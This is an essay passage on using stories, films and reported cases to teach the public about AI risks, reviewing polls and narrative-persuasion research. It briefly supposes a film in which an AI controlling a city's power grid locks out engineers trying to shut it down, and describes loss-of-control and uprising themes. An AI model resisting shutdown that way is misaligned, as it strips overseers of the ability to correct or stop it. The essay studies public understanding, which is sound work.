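# Storytelling as a way to teach the public about AI risks and impacts

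## What counts as a story, and what counts as AI literacy?

Storytelling about AI risk is the use of fiction, films, imagined futures and reported cases to help the public understand what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to people and societies. Some storytellers are entertainers. Others, including researchers, campaigners, journalists and teachers, want their audience to understand a danger, worry about it, rank it higher among political issues, or act on it. A story may achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

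Science communicators began using stories well before AI became a public issue. In the essay *The promise of the story*, Irani, Mocatta and colleagues sort this use of stories by how much the audience does. People may only read, hear or watch a story, they may discuss it in a workshop, or they may write their own. In some workshops, for example, participants invented future climate incidents and worked out how a community would deal with them. With most films, novels and news features about AI, people only read or watch. This keeps the cost per person low, but the storyteller seldom learns what the audience took from the story.

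### The parts of a story

Irani and colleagues use "narrative" and "story" interchangeably to mean a series of events connected by time and cause, often with characters and at least one narrator. A chain of causes is not enough, since a recipe has one (the cook heats the oil, so the onions brown) and nobody would call it a story. The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov held that something has to change, and described five stages: a settled state, a disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new settled state. In plainer terms, a story needs characters, a sequence of events, a conflict and some resolution, which may be a bad one.

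An invented case shows the difference this makes. A city uses AI software to look for fraud among people who receive help with their rent, and the software makes mistakes. Here is the harm as a statistic:

> Last year the city's fraud software wrongly stopped payments to 1,200 of the 30,000 households it checked.

As an argument:

> The software learned from old fraud cases that a sudden jump in income often means a hidden second job. Employers sometimes report the same wages twice, which produces the same jump. A clerk with a payslip could tell the difference in a minute, so the city should have a clerk check each case before payments stop.

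And as a short story:

> Denise Hall cleaned offices at night and had never been late with the rent. Her housing payment did not come on the first of March. She rang the benefits office three times. The third clerk told her that the system had flagged her for undeclared income, but he could not see what the income was. She borrowed £600 from her sister. In the seventh week, a volunteer at a law centre went through her payslips and found that her employer had reported January's wages twice. The city paid her back in May. She now keeps the payslips in order in a shoebox and has not applied for anything since.

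Someone who reads only the statistic learns that the error rate is 4%, but not how the errors happen. The argument includes a cause and a remedy. Denise's story also includes the cause, though only briefly, and gives a sense of what two months or more without the money were like, but readers can't tell from it how many such tenants the city has.

### Frames are not stories

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message stresses. A city might announce "New software saves taxpayers £2 million" while a tenants' group prints "Software cuts off 1,200 families". The first headline frames the system as a benefit and the second frames it as a risk, but neither has a character to follow or a sequence of events.

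Sociologists use the word more broadly, to mean the schemas through which people interpret the world and decide how to act. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such schemas in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found three ongoing debates: whether AI comes from top-down design or emerges from massive computing power, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

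Much research on "AI narratives" concerns frames in one of these senses. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Gilardi and co-authors that proposes four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (roughly, the view that AI development should go faster), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. Each is a position that a person can hold without having followed anyone through an event. The difference between a frame and a story matters in experiments, because a researcher who tests the effect of a headline about extinction learns little about the effect of a novel or a film.

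Scenarios are detailed and often dated accounts of one way the future could go. A scenario is a story if the people in it want things and run into trouble, but one that consists of dates and forecasts is closer to non-narrative writing, such as a recipe.

### Knowledge, concern, salience and action

AI risk literacy means knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, how harms could arise, how likely they are, and what could reduce them. Denise's story shows reasonably well how a harm arises and hints at a remedy. But it gives no information about likelihood, and a reader who concluded that the software is usually wrong would be badly calibrated, meaning that their sense of how likely an error is would be far from what the evidence supports.

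Concern is how worried people say they are. Salience is the priority they give an issue when they have to rank it against others. Action is what they do: write to a representative, change how they use a product, vote on the issue. Suppose a film shows an AI system that runs a city's electricity and locks out the engineers who try to switch it off. A researcher questions one viewer before and after, and gets these (invented) answers:

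| Outcome | Question | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | How could an AI system come to resist being switched off? | No idea | No idea |
| Concern | How worried are you about AI, from 0 to 10? | 4 | 7 |
| Salience | What is the country's most important problem? | Cost of living | Cost of living |
| Action | Have you done anything about AI this month? | No | No |

The film succeeded in making the viewer more worried, but not in informing the viewer or prompting a letter to a legislator. A good lesson on why chatbots make things up could instead add to a student's knowledge while leaving the student less worried.

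### The risks that the stories are about

Immediate harms are those that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and damage to vulnerable users, including people whose delusions an AI companion reinforces. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to commit fraud, break into computers or build a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. At the extreme, this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Gradual social change happens without a single defining event, as people hand over more of their work and decisions to AI and turn to it more for companionship.

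Some AI risks and harms are easier to turn into stories than others. Loss of control has an antagonist and a climax, misuse has a villain, and an immediate harm usually has a victim whom a journalist can interview. Gradual change has no obvious disruption, the second of Todorov's stages, so a writer has to invent one, which may mislead readers about how the change would happen.

### Where the public stands in 2026

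Americans were worried about AI before any new story reached them. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about it, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. The exception is adults under 30, whose share rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Jobs are a large part of the worry, with 71% of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

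The question's wording limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 people how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The answers record the balance between two feelings, but not how strong either is. Someone who finds chatbots mildly annoying and someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can both be in the 52%.

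How salient AI appears in polls depends heavily on how the pollster asks. The hardest test for an issue is an open question with no list of answers. In July, Gallup (2026) asked about 1,200 adults by telephone to name the most important problem facing the country, and they could name more than one. Government and poor leadership drew 28%, immigration 12% and the cost of living 11%. Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", drew less than half a percent and did not pass 1% in any month from January to July. Some people who fear for their jobs because of AI may have been counted under "unemployment/jobs", but that category drew only 1% in July.

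A question about the election gave much the same result. In another Pew survey, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues led with 29%, and AI was not among the issues that reached 4%. Asked in the same survey which party they agree with on AI policy, 51% of adults said neither, compared with 21% to 33% on the other eleven policy areas. It seems that many people do not yet think either party represents their views on AI.

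Far more people choose AI as an important issue when they can pick as many issues as they like. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Even so, more adults chose the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, with the remaining voters split among all other issues, including AI.

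Blue Rose Research found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, as reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. AI could still be far from the top of most people's minds, because abortion and the environment each drew 1% in Gallup's July poll, and guns drew less.

Agreeing with a policy is also different from treating it as a priority. EconoTimes also reported a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 91% of adults called guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address", and 72% of adults opposed building a data centre in their own community.

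Worry has not kept people from using AI. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that Americans were using chatbots more than ever. Most adults under 30 use them, and concern has risen fastest in that age group.

Knowledge is much harder to measure from the polls. In June 2025, 95% of US adults told Pew that they had heard at least a little about AI, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. That figure doesn't show how many could explain why a chatbot invents a fact. People's fears don't show how much they know either. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) collected the hopes and fears of 330 Americans and compared them with the published views of 100 prominent people in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the prominent people talked more about regulation. A survey doesn't show whether a person holds that fear because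 of a careful argument or because of a film.

The Pew and Gallup questions described here also don't cover where people learned what they believe about AI. Moreira and colleagues mention a study by Nader and co-authors that explored how media shape these beliefs, using an online survey and focus groups of people who make entertainment.

### How to read an effect size

Polls describe a population at one moment. To measure a story's effect, researchers show it to some people, show others something else or nothing, and compare the groups' answers. They usually express the difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around the average.

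If people who have not read a message rate their worry at 50 out of 100 on average, with an SD of 20, a message with an effect of 0.3 SD raises the average reader's rating by 6 points, to 56. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader is then more worried than about 62% of non-readers. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If one reader and one non-reader are picked at random, there is about a 58% chance that the reader is the more worried of the two. With an effect of 0.1 SD, the average reader is more worried than only about 54% of non-readers.

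Some researchers instead report a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. With equal numbers of readers and non-readers, a difference of 0.3 SD corresponds to an r of about 0.15.

The national trend gives a rough scale for judging effect sizes. The share of people who say they are "more concerned than excited" about AI rose from 37% to 52% between 2021 and 2026. If worry about AI follows a bell curve, and people's threshold for choosing that answer hasn't changed, that rise is a little under 0.4 SD. A message that raised the same feeling by 0.3 SD would therefore produce in a few minutes most of the change that five years of news, new products and personal experience did. The effect would have to last, though, and researchers who survey people only right after they read the message can't know whether it does.

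## How do stories change minds, and do they beat plain information?

Researchers have tested far more stories about disease and prejudice than about AI. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 papers on films, television series and radio dramas. About a third are about prejudice and stigma, another third are about other health topics, and the rest are about subjects such as voting, violence against women and climate change. The findings may not carry over fully to AI, but they show which explanations of how stories persuade have held up.

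Psychologists test an explanation of how stories persuade by looking for a mediator, a step between the message and the change of mind. If the proposed mediator is absorption, a story must absorb people more than a leaflet does, and among people who received the same message, those who were more absorbed must change their beliefs more. Multiplying the two effects gives the part of the story's influence that occurs through absorption. For example, if a story raises absorption by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), and each extra SD of absorption shifts beliefs by 0.2 SD, then the story shifts beliefs by 0.1 SD through absorption.

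### Transportation

Transportation means being absorbed in a story, with one's attention and feelings held by its events. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced the questionnaire that researchers typically use to measure it. Readers rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", from 1 to 7, for a total score between 15 and 105.

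Their main test story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a bestseller about how people die. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Across three experiments, readers who scored high on the questionnaire thought stabbings were more common than low scorers did. They were also more willing to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom and less inclined to see the world as just, although the story never states any of these views. Presenting the text as a newspaper report or as a short story made little difference.

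These are correlations, and people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and the earlier beliefs did not predict absorption. They then tried to change absorption directly, using a gentler story in which a boy and his dog, starving on an iceberg, refuse to kill each other for food. Some students read it as they would for pleasure, while others had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader and were less absorbed (59 on the absorption scale, against 64). On a 7-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the ordinary readers averaged 4.86, those looking for difficult words 4.65, and students who had not read the story 4.50. The two reading groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and absorption accounted for part of the difference.

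The difference in beliefs could have arisen simply because the word hunters took in less of the story. They remembered slightly less of it, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a true-or-false memory test, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they adjusted for a different measure of comprehension.

Later work supports the mechanism but suggests it is weak. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012) pooled a decade of studies and found that transportation correlates with intentions at r = 0.22, attitudes at 0.11 and beliefs at only 0.07. The most direct test, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), pooled experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message. Immediately afterwards, the story had an advantage of about 0.14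 SD, but transportation accounted for only 0.01 of that. Weeks or months later, the effect through transportation was indistinguishable from zero. No more than seven studies had measured transportation, so its true share could be larger, but this evidence suggests that most of a story's advantage comes from something else.

### Identification

Identification means taking on a character's point of view and feelings while following a story. Several studies have shown that stories can change attitudes through identification, according to *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field. The direction of the change depends on the character. In one experiment described in the review, Cohen and colleagues had participants read about two people who disagreed over demonstrations on an Israeli campus about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Readers who identified with the character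 on the other side became more moderate, while those who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme. A film in which a safety engineer argues with a chief executive could divide its audience in the same way.

Merely liking a character seems to do less to change minds. In Green and Brock's study, readers who were absorbed in the story liked Katie and her older sibling more than other readers did, but this liking helped explain only one of the four beliefs studied, that crime doesn't pay.

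### Counter-arguing

People tend to think up objections when they notice that someone wants to persuade them. A man who is told that chatbots could help a terrorist make a weapon may reply that the instructions are in the library anyway. If he is watching a thriller in which a terrorist uses a chatbot this way, he would have to stop following the plot to make the same objection. A story may also never state its claim, which leaves him nothing definite to dispute.

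Green and Brock asked readers of "Murder at the Mall" to circle any passages that did not ring true. Readers who were more absorbed in the story circled fewer. However, with only 69 participants, the researchers could not test whether a lack of objections changed people's beliefs.

Both halves of this explanation now have better evidence. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments and found that stories provoked 0.21 SD less resistance than non-narrative messages. They counted counter-arguing, anger, dismissing the message and feeling that it threatens one's freedom as resistance. In a separate set of 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less (r = −0.13). Neither result shows that people changed their minds because they resisted less. Engagement might lower resistance and change beliefs separately, or people who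 already agree might be both more engaged and less resistant.

Reducing objections does not always help the communicator, because people who stop looking for flaws in an argument may also stop noticing its strengths. In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker (2020) found in three experiments that putting facts inside a story can help or hurt persuasion. Green and Appel interpret the results to mean that weak facts gain from a story, while strong facts may do better alone. If so, campaigners with strong evidence about AI have less reason to put it in a story than those with weak evidence.

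### Vividness and memory

The mental images from a vivid story might make its events easier to recall and therefore seem more likely. Green and Appel note that few researchers have examined mental imagery directly. In one experiment they cite, people who practised imagining sights, sounds and smells became more absorbed in a story and behaved more helpfully afterwards than people who read it for leisure. This suggests that imagery matters, but the experiment does not separate the effect of imagery from that of absorption.

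The evidence on memory is stronger. A meta-analysis by Mar and colleagues, which Green and Appel also describe, found that people understand and recall stories more easily than explanatory texts. In experiments by Dahlstrom, readers were more likely to accept a claim if it caused a later event in the story, and the difference lasted two weeks. Everything in Denise Hall's case follows from her employer reporting her wages twice, so readers would probably remember that fact better than if it were mentioned in passing.

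Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how memory affects beliefs by giving people either a statistic or a story about a single instance, then measuring their beliefs immediately and a day later. Statistics had more influence at first, but their effect shrank by about 73% within a day, compared with 32% for stories. If a statistic moved someone's estimate by 10 points and a story moved it by 6, then 2.7 points of the statistic's effect and 4.1 points of the story's would remain a day later. At these rates, a story needs about 40% of the statistic's initial effect to have the larger effect the next day.

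Most of the gap arises because people fail to recall the information. *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024) reports that people recalled stories more accurately than statistics in tests, and that experiments traced the advantage to the stories' qualitative detail. Ease of recall therefore has better experimental support than most of the other mechanisms, but it helps people remember misleading cases as well as typical ones. In a column for the Japanese research institute RIETI, the economists warn that unrepresentative stories can leave people with lasting misperceptions. Someone who remembers Denise but forgets that the city's software is wrong 4% of the time may come to think that it is usually wrong.

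### One victim or many

Charities often show one hungry child instead of a famine statistic, on the theory that people respond more strongly to one described person than to a number. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. The usual explanation is sympathy, and *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) showed that reflection can easily weaken it. Donors who were taught that people give too little weight to statistical victims gave less to the identified victim and no more to statistical victims, so total giving fell.

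The identifiable victim effect now looks doubtful. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this research and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another well-known experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, in which people had given more to a single identified victim, and found no evidence for the effect among 2,003 American participants. An earlier analysis of 41 studies had estimated an average effect of r = 0.05, or about 0.1 SD, and found it reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as a photograph of one poor child who bears little blame.

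These studies mostly measure donations or other help, so a named victim may still help people understand a harm. But a writer can't assume that naming a victim of AI and showing their face will make the audience care more. Many such victims are adults whom the audience may partly blame, such as a man who followed a chatbot's medical advice.

### What touches the reader

People also connect stories with their own lives. Someone who reads about Denise may remember a late payment of her own and take it as further evidence that the story is true. Strange and Leung, whose work Green and Appel discuss, called these memories "remindings".

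Several studies suggest that this connection helps explain how stories persuade. Green and Appel report that memories supporting a story's message helped explain how transportation changes beliefs. In a study of smokers, thinking about oneself partly explained the link between absorption in an anti-smoking story and the intention to quit. In a study of African Americans, a narrator who was at first sceptical of the COVID-19 vaccine but changed her mind was more persuasive than one who had favoured it from the start, partly because listeners related her story to themselves.

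If a story contradicts people's personal experience, they may turn critical and stop being absorbed in it. Familiarity with the topic also correlates with transportation, or absorption in the story, at r = 0.22, according to van Laer and colleagues. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man at his fraternity reunion, those who found the story more realistic were more absorbed. Many people have argued with a benefits office or caught a chatbot in a mistake, but nobody has lived through a permanent loss of human control, so a writer covering that subject has to include something else familiar, such as a workplace or a family.

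### Stories compared with nothing

Stories do change people, whatever the mechanism. In *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion*, Sun, Li and Wang (2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. More recently, Rahmani and colleagues pooled 377 findings from 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people. In 63 of these comparisons, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. Stories moved attitudes by 0.276 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.316, intentions by 0.299 and behaviour by 0.21.

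*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reported similar figures from an earlier set of studies. The correlations were 0.17 for beliefs (roughly 0.35 SD), 0.19 for attitudes (0.39 SD), 0.17 for intentions (0.35 SD) and 0.23 for behaviour (0.47 SD), though the behaviour figure rests on only five studies.

Four details in the work of Rahmani and colleagues bear on what a film about AI could achieve.

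The average effect was 0.322 SD in laboratories and 0.276 SD online, but only 0.112 SD in field experiments, where people watch or listen in more natural conditions. The field average was not clearly different from zero. People in a laboratory have little to do except watch, but at home they can cook, talk or change the channel.

The effects of stories last, but they tend to shrink over time. Studies that measured outcomes more than a day after the story found an average effect of 0.199 SD, compared with 0.268 SD in studies that measured them immediately. That difference was not statistically significant, and it comes from comparing different studies. But in almost all the studies that questioned people both soon after the story and much later, the effect declined.

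The storyteller's purpose made no visible difference. Dramas commissioned to educate or persuade had an effect of 0.233 SD, and those made mainly as entertainment had an effect of 0.241 SD. The two kinds of drama mostly covered different topics in different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purpose, but it gives no reason to ignore ordinary thrillers.

Only four of the studies measured salience, or how much priority people gave to an issue. The average effect was 0.163 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.129 to 0.455, so stories may raise an issue's priority substantially or not at all. The lack of evidence is unfortunate for AI because Americans already worry about it but seldom name it as the country's most important problem.

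The results on beliefs also need careful reading, because researchers usually count any shift toward a story's message as an effect, whether or not the message is true. By that measure, "Murder at the Mall" succeeded when it led readers to think that stabbings in shopping centres were common, and a film would succeed if it convinced its audience that today's chatbots secretly control the power grid. An effect of 0.316 SD on beliefs is therefore evidence that stories can convey claims, but not that they make people's beliefs more accurate.

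### Stories compared with plain information

Comparing people who read a story with people who read nothing can't show whether the story form made the difference. Suppose that 20% of tenants who have read nothing know that a duplicate wage record can stop a housing payment, compared with 60% of those who have read Denise's story and 60% of those who have read a plain explanation. The story raises the share by 40 percentage points compared with reading nothing, but it does no better than the explanation, which is the comparison a city needs when choosing between the two texts.

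Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of this kind. Overall, stories had a larger effect by 0.231 SD, but the confidence interval ran from −0.133 to 0.595, so the data fit both a large advantage and a small disadvantage. The estimate was highest for attitudes (0.444), but its interval was very wide (−0.541 to 1.429). The estimate for beliefs was 0.008. None of the 14 comparisons measured priorities.

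Oschatz and Marker also pooled 14 studies, though not the same ones, since theirs included printed stories and had to measure outcomes twice. They found a smaller advantage, 0.14 SD, but it was statistically significant because their estimate was more precise, so the two results are compatible. In the follow-ups, one day to six months later, the advantage was 0.16 SD. It extended to behaviour, at 0.15 SD, but stories had no significant advantage on beliefs either time.

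For health messages, Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) pooled 25 studies in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* and found an overall effect of r = 0.063, or about 0.13 SD. The table compares these results. I converted correlations to SD, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Meta-analysis | Stories compared with | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Overall |
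| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braddock and Dillard | No message or an unrelated one | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | – |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Non-narrative message | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.44 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.23 (n.s.) |
| Oschatz and Marker, at once | Non-narrative message | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
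| Oschatz and Marker, later | Non-narrative message | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-narrative health message | – | – | – | 0.13 |

Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Their explanation is that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve reasoning, while stories and intentions mainly involve feeling. A larger analysis of 65 comparisons, with 13,113 participants, found almost no overall difference between statistics and stories (r = 0.016), though stories did better in health messages that urged prevention.

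Environmental risks may be a closer parallel to AI than cancer screening is, because many of them are gradual and hard to see. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. How much statistics influenced attitudes depended more on the circumstances, and local figures had a stronger effect. However, a heightened sense of risk is closer to concern than to knowledge.

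### Why the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between findings comes from differences in the comparison group. Stories have effects of around 0.3 SD on most outcomes when compared with no message. Their advantage over a good plain message is usually much smaller, so the 0.3 SD figure doesn't show that stories beat facts.

The outcome that studies measure explains more of their disagreement. Stories tend to change intentions and attitudes more than plain information does, though Zebregs and colleagues found the reverse for attitudes. Stories don't tend to have this advantage for beliefs. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment, measure different outcomes and reach opposite conclusions about storytelling.

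The medium may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for audio and video but not for print, and Choi and colleagues found that video strengthened the effect of stories on perceived risk. Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media. In the immediate tests that Oschatz and Marker pooled, printed stories had a larger advantage over non-narrative messages (0.23 SD) than stories in other media did (0.08 SD), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Rahmani and colleagues did not include print. It would be premature to conclude that books don't work or that a campaign needs a film.

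The results on beliefs matter most for AI risk literacy, and they are fairly consistent. In direct comparisons, stories have shown little or no advantage over plain information, and they may be less effective than statistics. A smaller set of experiments on correcting false claims fits this pattern. Green and Appel report that Ecker and colleagues found narrative and non-narrative corrections equally effective, though the texts were under 150 words and may have been too short to absorb readers.

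The memory experiments are the main reason to hesitate, because if people forget statistics within a day, a test straight after reading will underestimate the effect of stories. Oschatz and Marker looked for a delayed advantage on beliefs, but their estimate of 0.11 SD was too uncertain to show whether there is one. One practical answer is to use both stories and statistics. Green and Appel describe a review of vaccination messages in which the combination did slightly better than either alone, though few studies had tried it. Printing the city's error rate beneath Denise's story would give readers a story to remember and a number to judge it by.

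### The value of a larger audience

In all these experiments, the audience had already agreed to take part. Outside the laboratory, people may throw away a leaflet about software errors without reading it. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they can attract large and varied audiences, including people who would avoid an openly persuasive message.

A message's total effect depends on the number of people it reaches and the average change in each of them. Imagine that a tenants' group has £60,000 and wants residents to understand how fraud software can make mistakes. It could post a leaflet to 150,000 homes, or make a short film and put it online. All the numbers here are invented:

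| | Leaflet | Film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who read or watch it | 6,000 | 50,000 |
| Could explain the error before | 20% | 20% |
| Can explain it afterwards | 40% | 30% |
| People who have learned it | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Cost per person who has learned it | £50 | £12 |

The leaflet is twice as good at teaching each reader, but the film teaches about four times as many people. With 12,000 viewers, the film would teach as many people as the leaflet. In the work of Rahmani and colleagues, effects in the field were roughly a third of those in the laboratory. If the film's 10-point gain came from a laboratory test and shrank to a third at home, about 1,700 viewers would still learn how the error happens. The leaflet would probably lose some of its effect at home too.

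The example depends on the size and make-up of the film's audience. The film would be worse value than the leaflet if it attracted 5,000 people, or if it attracted 50,000 people who nearly all understood the error already. Most short films online have no guaranteed audience.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer stories. Rahmani and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, participants found a narrative film about cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than a didactic one. In the other, participants rated a video of breast cancer survivors' experiences above a purely informational version. Green and Appel cite a study in which people spent longer reading weight-loss messages with individual cases than messages with general figures.

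Enjoying a film in a study doesn't mean someone would choose to watch it in their free time, though. None of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled both compared a story with a non-narrative message and let people opt out. A later study let participants choose between a narrative and a list with the same content, but they couldn't avoid the topic. Rahmani and colleagues propose adding a third option on an unrelated topic, such as the weather or sport, which would be closer to the choice people face when a film about AI appears on their screen.

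## What has fiction taught people about AI?

Films about AI already reach the wide audience that a public campaign would want. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents said they had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. This makes the films' influence hard to measure, because there are few non-viewers to compare viewers with.

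### Servants, rebels and companions

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts. It traces stories about intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden maidens serve the god Hephaestus. Rebellion became a standard plot much later. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers destroy their masters, and the *Terminator* films and the series *Westworld* retell the story. Artificial companions are also an old idea. The hero of E.T.A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816) falls in love with a woman, discovers that she is an automaton and goes mad.

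Most of these machines have human bodies. The Royal Society suggests that people take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, such as C-3PO's work as a translator in *Star Wars*. Film is also a visual medium, and an actor playing a robot can show emotions that the audience recognises.

The stories also tend towards extremes, with AI either ending disease and drudgery or enslaving everyone. Frightening futures are easier to write because a plot is dull when nothing goes wrong, and studios like to finance films that resemble earlier successes. British newspapers often illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.

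There are plenty of exceptions. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs govern a whole society. One episode of *Black Mirror* reunites two dead lovers in a simulated world, and in another a man keeps digital copies of people as servants. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) finds great variety even among American stories about killer robots, and asks why the uprising became the version people usually cite.

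### What the British public had heard

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the stories into four hopes, each paired with a fear that grows out of it. For example, the hope of freedom from work comes with the fear of losing one's job. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots* (2019) to find out how widely these ideas had spread. The paper calls the eight ideas narratives, but respondents read only a sentence about each, with no characters or events.

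| Idea (shortened) | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease: AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance: AI strengthens our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
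| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to that of humans | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Two of the four hopes, a stronger military and a perfect friend, worried more people than they excited. The researchers suggest that respondents could see the downsides even though the hopes were described positively.

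The survey can't show how much of this came from fiction. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, which could mean a film, a news report or a friend. The survey's description of the uprising scenario also didn't mention an uprising. Someone may think that computers will become more powerful than people without expecting them to revolt, so the 30% who thought the scenario likely were not necessarily expecting a revolt like the one in *The Terminator*.

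An earlier question, which asked people to describe AI to a friend, gives a better clue. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, but 25% mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues consider the robot answers less accurate, since many robots are not very intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They think the confusion comes partly from film and fiction and partly from the real overlap between AI and robotics. A person who pictures an armed robot may not think of the software that stopped Denise Hall's housing payment.

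About 62% of respondents did not think they could influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" A film could greatly increase concern in an audience like this without leading anyone to act.

### Where people say their ideas come from

In a July 2019 survey, Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries where they had learned about AI. The most common sources were social media (45%), television reports (42%), and films and television shows (40%). One American respondent wrote that in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly".

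Far fewer people bring up fiction unprompted. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 US adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Robots came up in 554 answers and machine learning in 68. In the British survey, 14 people mentioned fiction. The share who name fiction ranges from about 2% to 40%, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

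None of these figures is good evidence that films changed anyone's attitude. People often don't know where their beliefs came from, and they may mention a film because it is a quick way to express a fear they already had. An Australian in the survey by Kelley and colleagues wrote that AI could be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)", but we can't tell whether the film gave them that idea.

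The figures are also old. In 2019, only 13% of respondents said they had learned about AI from using products that contain it. People's own experience probably matters more now that chatbots are common. *From tools to thieves* (2025) instead collects the metaphors Americans use for AI, because people often struggle to put their views of a complicated technology into words.

### Do people who watch more think differently?

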